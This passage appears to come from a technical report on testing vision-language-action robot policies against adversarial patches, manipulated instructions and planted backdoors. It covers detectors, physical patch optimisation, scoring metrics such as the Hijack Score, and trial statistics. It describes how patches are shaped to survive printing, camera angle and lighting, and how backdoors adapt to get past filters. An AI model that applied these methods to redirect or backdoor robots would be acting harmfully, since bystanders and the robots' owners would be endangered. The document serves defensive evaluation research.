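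*TMT* (2026) describes a detector trained on trusted runs that contain no trigger. One part checks whether the VLA's internal representation of its input looks normal, and the other checks how that representation changes from one layer to the next. The detector was trained on three LIBERO tasks and tested on seven others, using backdoored copies of OpenVLA-OFT. The backdoors were GoBA, which redirects the robot to another goal when a certain object is present, and DropVLA, which makes it open its gripper.

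| Backdoor | TMT: detected | TMT: false alarms | TrustVLA: detected | TrustVLA: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | 100% | 0.57% | 100% | 0.57% |
| GoBA | 83.43% | 8.57% | 18% | 50.86% |
| DropVLA | 73.6% | 0% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

TrustVLA's results may understate what it can do, because they come from a competitor's adaptation of it, in a comparison that *TMT* calls post hoc. Even so, a tester who had tried both detectors only on BadVLA would have thought them equally good. GoBA is harder to detect because each of the robot's movements looks reasonable and only the goal is wrong.

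At the false-alarm rate measured for GoBA, TMT would raise about 17 false alarms a day on a robot that did 200 normal runs daily. The detector's second part starts only after the first has flagged a suspicious run on a familiar task. On new tasks, the first part alone caught just 15.2% of DropVLA's triggered runs. In a small test on a real arm, TMT detected every triggered run without a false alarm, but so did a much older method for spotting unusual data.

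Removing a backdoor is easier for someone who knows the trigger. In *TMT*, retraining raised task success with the trigger present from almost nothing to between 92% and 96%, but it relied on pairs of scenes with and without the trigger. Attackers can adapt to filters that try to remove unknown triggers from images. Rathbun and colleagues tested one such filter, which cut their attack's success to 18%. They then trained the backdoor to respond to what remained of the trigger after filtering, and no setting of the filter both stopped the attack and preserved the agent's performance.

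Before relying on a detector, a tester can plant a harmless backdoor in a copy of the robot's model and check whether the detector finds it. If the detector misses it, then finding nothing in the real model is very little evidence that the model is clean. If the detector finds it, the tester has learned how well it detects that kind of trigger, and should repeat the test with other kinds.

### Where the data and weights came from

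Normal performance can't rule out a backdoor, and neither can a detector that finds nothing, so the evaluation also has to cover where the model came from. The tester should ask who supplied the demonstrations and rewards, whose weights the developer started from, and who could change any of these during training. Fu and colleagues note that users of VLAs usually can't audit this, so the developer has to provide the records.

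A policy trained on clean data can still contain a backdoor. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025) describes one that an adversary adds after training by editing some of the policy's connections, with little effect on performance when the trigger is absent. The tester should therefore record a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights at the end of training, and check that the tested model and the one on the deployed robot both match it. A match shows only that the weights haven't changed since training ended. If the developer can't account for the weights or data they started from, the test report should list planted behaviour as a risk that testing has not excluded.

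## Repeating the test on physical robots

Most of the success rates so far come from simulators, where an adversary can write exact numbers into the robot's input. In a real room, somebody has to print the patch and put it where the camera will record it. The printer, the lighting and the lens can all change the patch's colours before they reach the policy. An attack that works in simulation can fail for any of these reasons. A physical test can also overstate an attack's success rate, because real robots make more mistakes even when nobody is attacking them.

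### What changes outside the simulator

In TRACO's simulated patch tests, a program pasted the patch over the same pixels of every image, so the patch was always flat, square to the camera and in front of everything else. A sheet of paper on a wall usually appears skewed, and the robot's arm may pass in front of it.

Ye and colleagues model the skew with a homography, the standard formula for how a flat surface appears to a camera. A point (u, v) on the sheet appears in the image at (x, y):

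x = (h₁₁u + h₁₂v + h₁₃) / (h₃₁u + h₃₂v + h₃₃)

y = (h₂₁u + h₂₂v + h₂₃) / (h₃₁u + h₃₂v + h₃₃)

The nine numbers h depend on where the camera and the sheet are. The division makes the far side of the sheet look smaller. Suppose u runs from 0 at the near edge to 1 at the far edge, and the first formula reduces to x = 100u / (1 + 0.25u). The near half of the sheet then covers about 44 pixels and the far half about 36. The adversary applies the formula during optimisation to design the patch for the skewed view. A single set of numbers won't work for a camera on the robot's wrist, because the camera moves with the arm.

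To correct for printed colours, Ye and colleagues photographed a printed colour chart with the robot's own camera and fitted a cubic formula that predicts how the camera will record each colour. Because the light can change afterwards, they also varied the brightness and added noise at random during optimisation, and looked for the patch δ that works best on average:

minimise over δ: average over random changes t of loss(t(δ))

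For this preparation, the adversary needs the VLA's weights, pictures from the robot's camera, and a good idea of where the patch will hang. A visitor who has only downloaded the weights would have to guess what the camera sees and where the patch will be, so describing this adversary's access only as "white-box" in a test report understates it.

Blur and compression seem to matter less. Wang and colleagues computed a patch from only the opening images of a run and measured an average failure rate of 81.0% in simulation. The rate was 80.2% after digital blurring and 79.2% after compression.

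A textured ball avoids the problem of a skewed sheet, but it may be out of view of some cameras. In simulated tests by Yang and colleagues, the ball cut the success rate of RDT, a VLA that controls two arms, by 32.3 percentage points when all three cameras recorded it and by 15.8 points when only one did. A ball with a radius of 5 cm reduced success less than one of 3 cm because it was often partly out of frame.

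Messy conditions don't necessarily protect the robot. In simulation, the ball lowered RDT's average success from 57.1% to 25.7% on a clean table, and from 33.5% to 2.1% with random lighting, materials and clutter. Those conditions had already made the tasks harder, which left the robot less able to tolerate the ball.

Timing also differs on a physical robot, because a simulator can pause while the network computes, but a real hand may keep moving. If the hand travels at 10 cm a second and the computation takes a fifth of a second, the hand will have moved 2 cm by the time the new command arrives. The robot therefore reaches states that never occurred while the adversary was optimising the attack.

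Finally, the best place for a patch in the image may not be usable in a real room. Wang and colleagues choose the place using the model's attention, which measures how strongly the network connects parts of the image with words in the instruction. This worked better than random placement in simulation, but in a room the chosen pixels may correspond to a point in mid-air or to the spot where the robot has to work. For their physical test they put an 18 cm square on a rigid stand facing the camera, which an attacker would struggle to do unnoticed in a busy kitchen.

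### What the physical robots did

| Attack | Robot and user's task | Trials | Success at user's task, without → with attack | Did the robot do what the adversary chose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRACO patch on the wall | SO-101 arm, pick up a toy bee | 15 per condition | 100% → not reported | Yes, picked up a watch in 8 trials |
| Older patch, same place | Same | 15 per condition | 100% → not reported | Yes, in 4 trials |
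| Patch from opening images | ROKAE arm, put a bottle in a pot | 50 per condition | 72% → 12% | No task chosen |
| Patch from opening images | ROKAE arm, move a toy tiger between bowls | 50 per condition | 58% → 8% | No task chosen |
| Textured ball | Aloha two-armed robot with RDT, five tasks | Not stated | 43.2% → 17.6% | No task chosen |
| Textured ball | Aloha two-armed robot with π₀, five tasks | Not stated | 60.2% → 28.4% | No task chosen |
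| DURA patch | Franka arm, put bread in a basket | Demonstration only | No rates | Stood still or moved forward, as chosen |
| Changed instruction | SO-100 arm | No count in the main text | "Collapses" | Reported, without a rate in the main text |

The wall-patch test is the only one with a count of how often the robot did the adversary's task. The arm ran a GR00T policy that Ye and colleagues had adapted to it. Without a patch, it picked up the bee in all 15 trials when asked for the bee, and the watch in 14 of 15 when asked for the watch. With the patch, it picked up the watch in 8 of 15 trials, more than half as often as when it was asked for the watch.

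These trials are better evidence that a printed patch can redirect the arm than that TRACO beats the older method, which matches recorded movements. If the two patches were equally effective, chance would still produce a gap of at least four trials, in either direction, about a quarter of the time. It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from the pattern, because Ye and colleagues report no trials with a random print on the wall. Any bright print might confuse the arm and sometimes make it grab the watch by accident. Random patterns almost never had this effect in their simulated tests, but a real arm could behave differently.

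The rates on hardware, 53% and 27%, are not far from GR00T's rates with simulated patches, 51% and 36%. The tasks were different, so the similarity may be a coincidence. Li and colleagues' backdoor did about as well on a real arm, but in that case the adversary had tampered with the training data.

The DURA demonstration in *Hidden in Plain Sight* has no success rate, but its design is good. Somebody put the printed patch in view of the camera while the arm was moving bread, and the arm stopped. When the patch was gone the arm carried on, and when it came back the arm stopped again. A coincidence is unlikely to follow the patch in and out of view like this. However, the same sequence with an ordinary picture would be needed to show that the arm wasn't simply reacting to a new object. Standing still is a prescribed action, and the bread didn't go anywhere the adversary had picked. (The success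 rates that the paper labels "physical" come from simulated trials.)

Wang and colleagues' patch and Yang and colleagues' ball only made robots fail. The drops in success in the 50-trial tests are too large to be chance, and the ROKAE arm lost more than four fifths of its usual successes. But neither physical test included a plain sheet or a plain ball for comparison. A 6 cm ball on a work table is unfamiliar whatever its texture, and that may explain some of the lost success.

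Yang and colleagues also give a "transfer rate" of 81.4% for RDT and 82.2% for π₀. This is the percentage-point drop in success rate on hardware, divided by the drop for the same tasks on a clean simulated table. In one task, for example, RDT's success rate fell 32 points on hardware and 39 in simulation, which gives 82%. The transfer rates are below 100% because both models succeeded less often on hardware even before the attack. As a share of those successes, the loss was slightly larger on hardware. Over the five tasks, RDT lost 59% of its successes on hardware and 54% in simulation, and π₀ lost 53% and 51%.

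A typed instruction doesn't have to be printed or captured by a camera, so it avoids most of the obstacles that a patch faces. Puthumanaillam and colleagues fine-tuned several VLAs on a small set of recordings from an SO-100 arm and repeated their attack with slightly altered instructions. They used the same success rule as in simulation, which requires the robot to produce the adversary's result and not just fail at its task, and they conclude that the attack redirects physical robots too. The hardware finding they describe in the text is weaker. They say that success at the original task "collapses", which could also happen without the robot producing the adversary's result.

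Searching for an adversarial instruction is much slower on a real arm than in simulation. Running 128 candidates at two minutes each, including the time to put everything back, would take more than four hours. Nobody can return a bowl to exactly the same spot every time, so an instruction that keeps working on a real table works despite small changes in the starting position, which the simulated tests excluded.

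### Running the comparison

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a poster can make the kitchen robot put a cup in the bin instead of the sink. The tester should first run trials without a poster, asking the robot to put the cup in the sink in some and in the bin in others.

The tester then hangs three prints of the same size in the same place in turn: an ordinary picture, random colours and the optimised patch. Mixing the trials is better than finishing all those with one print before starting the next, because daylight changes, motors warm up and somebody may bump the camera. Marks on the table help the tester return the cup to roughly the same place. The person who records where the cup ended up should work from video that doesn't show which print was on the wall.

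With five conditions, 50 trials each and two minutes per trial, this takes a little over eight hours. Choosing the attack in the simulator first saves robot time. The ordinary picture is still worth keeping, because it is usually the most informative condition to add when there is time for only one.

The tester should also try the finished patch in other positions. An attacker must be able to measure the room to use a patch that works only within a few centimetres of its planned position, but needs only brief access to the room to tape up one that works anywhere on the wall.

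### People who interfere with a robot

A person can also disturb a robot directly, by pulling things out of its gripper or standing in its way. Researchers first used this kind of interference to train robots. Lerrel Pinto and colleagues had a second robot arm shake or snatch objects the first had picked up, so that the first would learn to grip more firmly. In *Robot Learning via Human Adversarial Games*, Duan, Wang and colleagues (2019) replaced the second arm with a person.

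That study used a simulated robot. Each of 25 participants spent about ten minutes at a keyboard trying to pull one object from the grasp of a virtual Baxter arm, in any of six directions. The arm earned full reward if its grasp withstood the pull and less if it didn't. Afterwards, a program tested each trained arm on 50 grasps, with a random pull after each.

The benefit depended on the object. An arm that had practised alone kept hold of a bottle in 4% of tests, compared with 40% for arms that had practised against a person. For a stick, the figures were 18% and an average of 67%. For a half-nut, both figures were 36%, because almost any grasp the arm found was already firm. People were not significantly better adversaries than a program that learned where to pull.

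One reason was that some participants didn't behave like adversaries. Duan and colleagues describe one who noticed that certain pulls were difficult for the robot and stopped using them, although participants had been told to make it fail. A tester who recruits people to attack a robot should therefore check what they did, and not assume that the robot is robust because ten friendly volunteers couldn't make it fail. Real bystanders may be less considerate. Duan and colleagues cite studies in which people, especially children, were hostile and even abusive towards robots.

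These participants only tried to make the robot fail. For a behaviour-targeted test, the tester would ask people to get the cup into the bin and tell them what they may do, such as moving objects, showing pictures or speaking to the robot. An attempt should count as a success only if the robot carried the cup to the bin because of something it sensed or heard. Sliding the bin under the gripper at the last moment would not count, because the robot would still have released the cup exactly where it should.

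### Telling a break-in from a deceived robot

The same question arises when a robot, drone or vehicle outside a laboratory does what an outsider wants. An intruder who takes over the controls can drive the machine without involving its policy. Wang and colleagues point out that false data sent over a network can disrupt a robot's planning, and that the Robot Operating System, a common software framework, contains exploitable weaknesses. Such an incident is a reason to fix the software, but it isn't evidence of how the policy responds to a patch, a sign or a misspelt instruction.

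Some incidents fall between a computer break-in and an outside attack on a learned policy. An intruder may break into the robot's computer and alter the camera images that the policy receives. False satellite signals can misdirect a drone without a break-in, but they may affect ordinary navigation software rather than a learned policy. An investigator can separate these cases by asking which component chose the movement and whether its input was false.

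A lack of public cases of strangers steering a working robot through its camera or instructions would be only weak evidence that the danger is small. When a poster causes a robot to pick up the wrong item, the error looks much like an ordinary mistake, and the owner may never notice the poster. The number of cases also depends on how many robots with vulnerable policies work where strangers can reach them.

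Owners can make such cases easier to recognise by keeping the images, instructions and commands from the minutes before an unexpected action. An investigator can then rerun the policy on the saved images, first as they are and then with the suspicious object painted out. If the robot's next movement changes from the bin to the sink, the object probably caused the error, though showing that somebody put it there on purpose takes further evidence.

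## Scoring the test and judging the result

The term "attack success rate" has several meanings in published work, so a rate of 70% does not necessarily show that an adversary controlled the robot. *Hidden in Plain Sight* defines it as the share of trials in which the robot fails its own task. *SABER* (2026), which presents an attack framework for VLAs, defines it as the drop in the robot's success rate. In AttackVLA, Li and colleagues use three versions, which count trials in which the robot fails, stays still throughout, or performs the adversary's sequence. Ye and colleagues count only trials in which the robot completes the adversary's task.

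Suppose the kitchen robot puts the cup in the sink in 80 of 100 trials without an attack. Under attack, it puts the cup in the sink in 30 trials and in the bin, where the adversary wants it, in 20. It stands still throughout 15 trials and drops the cup in the other 35. (The numbers are invented.)

| What counts as success for the adversary | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| The robot fails the user's task | 70% |
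| The drop in the user's success rate | 50 points |
| The robot stays still throughout | 15% |
| The robot completes the adversary's task | 20% |

All four figures describe the same 100 trials, and only the last one measures task redirection.

### The counts a report needs

Trials without an attack should measure how often the robot completes the user's task, and how often it completes the adversary's task when someone openly asks for it. Trials under attack should measure how often the user's task fails and how often the robot completes the adversary's. The tester also needs a control with random noise at the same attack budget.

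Li and colleagues warn that a failure under attack may be due to the robot's own limits, and their hardware trials illustrate the problem. A printed patch had a success rate of 42.5%, meaning the arm failed its task that often. But backdoored copies of the same kind of model failed 40% of their trials with no trigger present. Unless the copy that faced the patch was much more reliable, the patch may have caused very few of its failures.

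A robot can complete both the user's task and the adversary's in one trial, for example by putting cream cheese in a bowl and turning on the stove. Ye and colleagues count this as a success for the adversary, but Puthumanaillam and colleagues don't, because they also require the user's task to fail. Readers can apply either rule if the tester records whether each trial completed the user's task, the adversary's, both or neither.

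The success rate also depends on which trials are counted. Puthumanaillam and colleagues' rate of 91.8% on OpenVLA covers only pairs of tasks that the robot could complete when asked. OpenVLA completed the adversary's task in 69.4% of cases when asked, so if the attack never worked on the excluded pairs, the rate over all pairs would be at most about 64%. The 91.8% measures how often an adversary can trigger a task the robot is able to do, while the rate over all pairs measures how often an adversary would succeed with an arbitrary task.

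The noise control should match the attack in size, position and number of attempts. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, the VLA π₀-FAST failed 14.5% of LIBERO trials with no patch, 20.8% with an ordinary picture in the patch's place, and 31.3% under an older black-box attack. The failure rate was about 17 points higher under the attack than with no patch, and about six of those points come from having any picture there.

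### The Hijack Score

A success rate doesn't distinguish a robot that almost completed the adversary's task from one that ignored the attack. Huang, Zhu and colleagues introduced the Hijack Score with TRAP to make this distinction, and Ye and colleagues also use it for TRACO. The score compares the path of the robot's hand under attack with two reference paths from successful runs without an attack. In the source run, the robot does the user's task, and in the target run, it does the adversary's.

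H = (s_tgt − s_src) / (s_tgt + s_src + c)

s_tgt = 1 / (d_tgt + c) and s_src = 1 / (d_src + c)

Here d_tgt and d_src are the distances from the attacked path to the target and source paths, and c is a constant, 0.000001, that prevents division by zero. The distances come from dynamic time warping, a method that pairs the points of two paths in order and can pair one point with several on the other path. It adds up the gaps between paired points, and the score uses this total divided by the combined length of the two sequences. Moving along the same path more slowly therefore adds little or no distance.

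If the attacked path is 0.1 from the target path and 0.4 from the source path, s_tgt is 10 and s_src is 2.5. The score is then 7.5 / 12.5 = 0.6. Without the tiny constant, the formula simplifies to

H = (d_src − d_tgt) / (d_src + d_tgt)

The score is close to 1 when the robot follows the adversary's path, close to −1 when it follows the user's, and 0 when it is equally far from both. It depends only on the ratio of the two distances. A robot at a distance of 1 from the adversary's path and 4 from the user's scores 0.6, and so does a robot at distances of 10 and 40. A robot that strayed far from both paths can therefore score as high as one that followed the adversary's path closely.

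A positive score can also go with a low success rate. When Ye and colleagues tested a patch that targeted only InstructVLA's plan, the average score was 0.06, but the robot completed the adversary's task in 11.2% of trials. With patches on OFT, TRACO raised the score from 0.110 to 0.125 while the success rate fell from 23.6% to 19.2%. The score is based on the hand's position and doesn't measure whether the gripper is holding anything. If the hand travels to the orange but closes a moment too early, it can score well for following nearly the right path even though it fails to pick up the orange.

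An average score can also hide large differences between runs. The average could be 0.06 because every run stayed about midway between the two paths, or because half the runs scored 0.6 and the other half −0.48. The tester should therefore show the scores of individual runs.

The Hijack Score is most useful when an attack rarely or never succeeds. In the LIBERO patch tests, the average score under random noise was −0.645, which means the robots mostly kept to the user's path. If a patch raises the score to 0 without a single completed task, it has still changed where the robot goes, and a stronger attack might succeed.

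Yang and colleagues use a simpler measure, trajectory discrepancy, which compares the hand's positions with and without the attack. It can reveal an effect even when the robot still completes its task. But it doesn't distinguish a hand that went to the object the adversary chose from one that strayed just as far in a direction that doesn't help the adversary.

### Putting rewards on a common scale

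Meta-World gives reward for partial progress, and some tasks are more generous than others. An adversary's raw reward is therefore hard to compare between tasks. A fairer measure sets the reward under random noise to 0% and the reward of an arm trained for the adversary's task to 100%:

normalised reward = (attack − noise) / (trained arm − noise)

For closing a drawer, the formula gives (4,760 − 1,069) / (4,868 − 1,069), or about 97%. The table shows the formula's results for five of the tasks on which Yamabe and colleagues tested the black-box version of BIA.

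| Adversary's task | Noise | BIA | Trained arm | Normalised reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a drawer | 1,069 | 4,760 | 4,868 | 97% | 100% |
| Lock a door | 589 | 2,043 | 3,845 | 45% | 50% |
| Turn a tap on | 1,372 | 3,031 | 4,544 | 52% | 12% |
| Open a drawer | 841 | 1,556 | 4,713 | 18% | 0% |
| Open a window | 322 | 566 | 4,508 | 6% | 12% |

Normalising rewards can reverse a comparison between tasks. PA-AD earned a higher raw reward for turning a tap on (1,420) than for turning it off (1,241). But noise alone earned 1,372 and 897 on these tasks, so PA-AD's normalised rewards were about 2% and 9%. Its success rates, 0% and 4%, were in the same order as the normalised rewards.

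Even a normalised reward can't replace a success rate. The attacked arm earned a normalised reward three times as high for opening a drawer as for opening a window, yet it never opened the drawer and sometimes opened the window. The reward can also exceed 100%, as it did for pressing a handle down (103%), because 100% is the trained arm's reward, which isn't necessarily the highest possible.

### What a few trials can show

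TRACO's printed patch redirected a real arm in 8 of 15 trials, and the older attack did so in 4 of 15. Rates from so few trials need an interval that shows how far chance could have moved them. The Wilson interval, which Edwin Wilson proposed in 1927, works reasonably well for small samples. For an observed share p in n trials, its centre and half-width are

centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) / (1 + z²/n)

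with z = 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 8 of 15, the centre is 0.527 and the half-width 0.225, so the interval runs from about 30% to 75%. For 4 of 15 it runs from about 11% to 52%.

The tester should also calculate an interval for the difference between the two attacks' rates, because one attack may be better even if their separate intervals overlap. A standard method by Robert Newcombe, which combines the two Wilson intervals, puts TRACO's advantage between −8 and +54 percentage points, so TRACO may be far better than the older attack on this arm or slightly worse. If the true rates were 53% and 27%, the tester would need about 50 trials with each patch for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

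An attack that never succeeds in testing may still work some of the time. If its true success rate were 10%, all 30 trials in a test would fail about 4% of the time, since 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04. So 0 successes in 30 trials is compatible with a true rate near 10%. When there are no successes, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives an approximate upper limit on the true rate. To bring that limit down to 1%, the tester needs 300 trials without a success.

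These calculations assume that trials are independent, but in simulation they often aren't. Each of Ye and colleagues' LIBERO rates comes from 250 trials: five task pairs, ten layouts per pair and five runs per layout. If all five runs on a layout always ended the same way, the 250 trials would give only as much information as 50. The margin around a rate of 85% would then be about 10 points either way instead of 4. Adding layouts usually gives more information than repeating runs on the same ones.

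### How an evaluation can mislead

A weak attack can make a vulnerable robot look safe. Bai and colleagues used two attacks, PA-AD and RAT, to try to make a Meta-World arm trained on a door-locking task move the object to the wrong place. With the same number of preference labels, PA-AD succeeded in 3.5% of trials and RAT in 87%.

Weak attacks may also partly explain why Yamabe and colleagues never got a drawer-closing arm to open the drawer. Bai and colleagues report that RAT succeeded at this task in 85.5% of trials. The victims were trained with different algorithms, so the comparison isn't exact. But SA-RL with the true reward did almost equally badly in both studies, succeeding in about 1% of trials in one and none in the other, which suggests that the choice of attack accounts for some of the difference.

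If attacks give very different results, some of them may be weak. An attack may also be weak if it doesn't improve with a bigger budget. The tester can also try the attack on a victim that is known to be easy to steer. If it fails there too, its failure on the real victim is little evidence that the real victim is robust. If the victim has a defence, the tester also has to adapt the attack to it.

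A close match to the recorded movements can be misleading when the targets are fixed, so the tester should measure the error in states the robot reaches under attack. When Ye and colleagues did this, the average error was 30% lower with rebuilt targets than with fixed ones, and the error was lower in 42 of 50 combinations of task and layout.

More optimisation can also make an attack less effective. The robot made less progress than in the previous round in 21.9% of comparisons without TRACO's focus on the point where progress stalls, and in 7.7% with it. The tester should therefore keep the version of the attack that performed best in complete runs, which may not be the last one.

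If the tester uses only one layout, or only the layouts that helped build the attack, a high success rate may not carry over to a rearranged table. The tester should keep some layouts out of both building the attack and choosing its settings. One of TRACO's settings is how far the hand may stray from a reference path and still count as on course. Raising it to 16 cm sharply reduced success on new layouts. A tester who picks such a setting by looking at results on new layouts needs another set for the final test, because the first set has now helped build the attack.

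The wording of the instruction can matter just as much, but it doesn't affect every attack, and a test that uses only one wording can't show which attacks depend on it. When Ye and colleagues added context to the user's request, TRAP's success rate on InstructVLA fell from 64.0% to 16.8%. TRACO's whole-image attacks in LIBERO were unaffected, at 85.6% compared with 85.2%.

Averages can hide a task on which a defence has failed completely. Yamabe and colleagues trained arms with a form of policy smoothing that is strongest early in each run. Across ten tasks, the average reward of the most successful attack fell 60%, from 3,229 to 1,282. But on the drawer-closing task it rose from 4,760 to 4,860, almost exactly what an arm trained for that task earns, so the defence gave no protection there. Averages over test suites have the same weakness. Li and colleagues' backdoor had an average success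 rate of 48% on π₀-fast, but 10% in one LIBERO suite and 82% in another.

### A table for the whole evaluation

The table below lists what a robustness evaluation should test and why. The last column applies it to Ye and colleagues' study of TRACO.

| What to test | Reason | In the TRACO study |
|---|---|---|
| Both tasks without an attack | Separates the attack's effect from the robot's ordinary mistakes | On the real arm, 100% for the user's task and 93% for the adversary's |
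| The user's task under attack | Failure can be harmful in itself | Not one of the two main measures |
| The adversary's task under attack | Shows directly whether the adversary got what they wanted | Yes, the main measure |
| Random noise at the same budget | Separates the pattern's effect from that of any disturbance | Yes in simulation; no printed noise on the real arm |
| Several attacks, including one that updates its targets | A weak attack makes the robot look safe | Yes, older attacks with and without TRACO |
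| Several budgets | Shows how much the adversary has to change | Yes, on one model |
| New layouts | The attack may work only where the adversary built it | Yes, ten per task pair in LIBERO and five in SimplerEnv |
| New wordings | Users phrase requests differently | Yes, paraphrases and extra context |
| Different levels of access | An insider's success rate may not apply to a stranger | Partly: patches moved to a related model |
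| Other means of influence, such as words | A robot may resist one and not another | Camera images only |
| Behaviour planted in training | Ordinary tests miss it without the trigger | Outside the study's scope |
| Any defence, against an attacker who knows about it | A defence may stop only the attacks its designers expected | No defences tested |
| A physical robot | Printing, lighting and timing can change the result | One arm, one task pair, 15 trials per condition |
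| Each task separately, with counts and intervals | Averages and small samples mislead | Main results are averages over five task pairs, without intervals |

The study is much stronger evidence about simulated robots than about physical ones. An owner deciding whether to let visitors hang posters near a robot would first need a printed control and more trials on a real arm.

### What existing suites cover

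AttackVLA covers failure under attack, planted behaviour, physical trials and, for its backdoors, normal performance without the trigger. It also measures whether the robot completes sequences chosen by the adversary, but only for Li and colleagues' own backdoor. A tester therefore can't use its attacks on finished models to find out whether anyone could redirect the robot with a poster.

*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, describes VLA-Risk, a benchmark with 296 scenarios and 3,784 episodes. The benchmark's attacks come through both images and language, and each concerns the object, the action or the space in which the robot acts. VLA-Risk therefore helps with the rows on means of influence and variety of scenes. It averages about 13 episodes per scenario, which is enough to support conclusions about groups of scenarios but not about any single one.

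*SABER* also measures how many times longer the robot's sequence of actions becomes under attack, and how many times more often the robot violates a constraint. A success rate misses both harms, because a robot that takes twice as long or knocks something over may still put the cup in the sink. These ratios need the original counts beside them, because a fivefold increase could mean going from one violation in 1,000 trials to five, or from 100 to 500. All the robots attacked in *SABER* completed more than 90% of their tasks without an attack, so ordinary failures obscure the attack's effect less than they would with weaker robots.

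Buyers can check a robot developer's safety report or a proposed standard against the same table. They should first check whether the document measures performance on the adversary's task under attack, and then how it defines success. A long list of attacks with high failure rates doesn't provide this information.

### From a success rate to a decision

The acceptable attack success rate depends on how much harm the target behaviour would cause and how often the adversary can try, so no single rate can serve as the threshold for safety. Huang, Zhu and colleagues give the example of a robot that hands someone a knife instead of an apple. A rate that is tolerable when the robot would only misplace a cup would be far too high in that case.

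A poster can stay on the wall all day. If it redirects the robot in 5% of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one redirection in 20 runs is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. At 200 runs a day, even a 1% rate would mean about two redirections daily. An attack that takes a visitor an hour to set up each time would be less worrying at the same rate.

The written result should therefore include the adversary's access, the attack budget, the number of successes and trials, and the result of the control. For GR00T, TRACO's patch results could be reported as: "An adversary with the model's weights, using a patch over 3.5% of the image, redirected the robot in 120 of 250 simulated trials on new layouts. Random noise over the same area redirected it in none." The 120 successes came from the best attack tried so far, and a better one could raise the number without any change to the robot.
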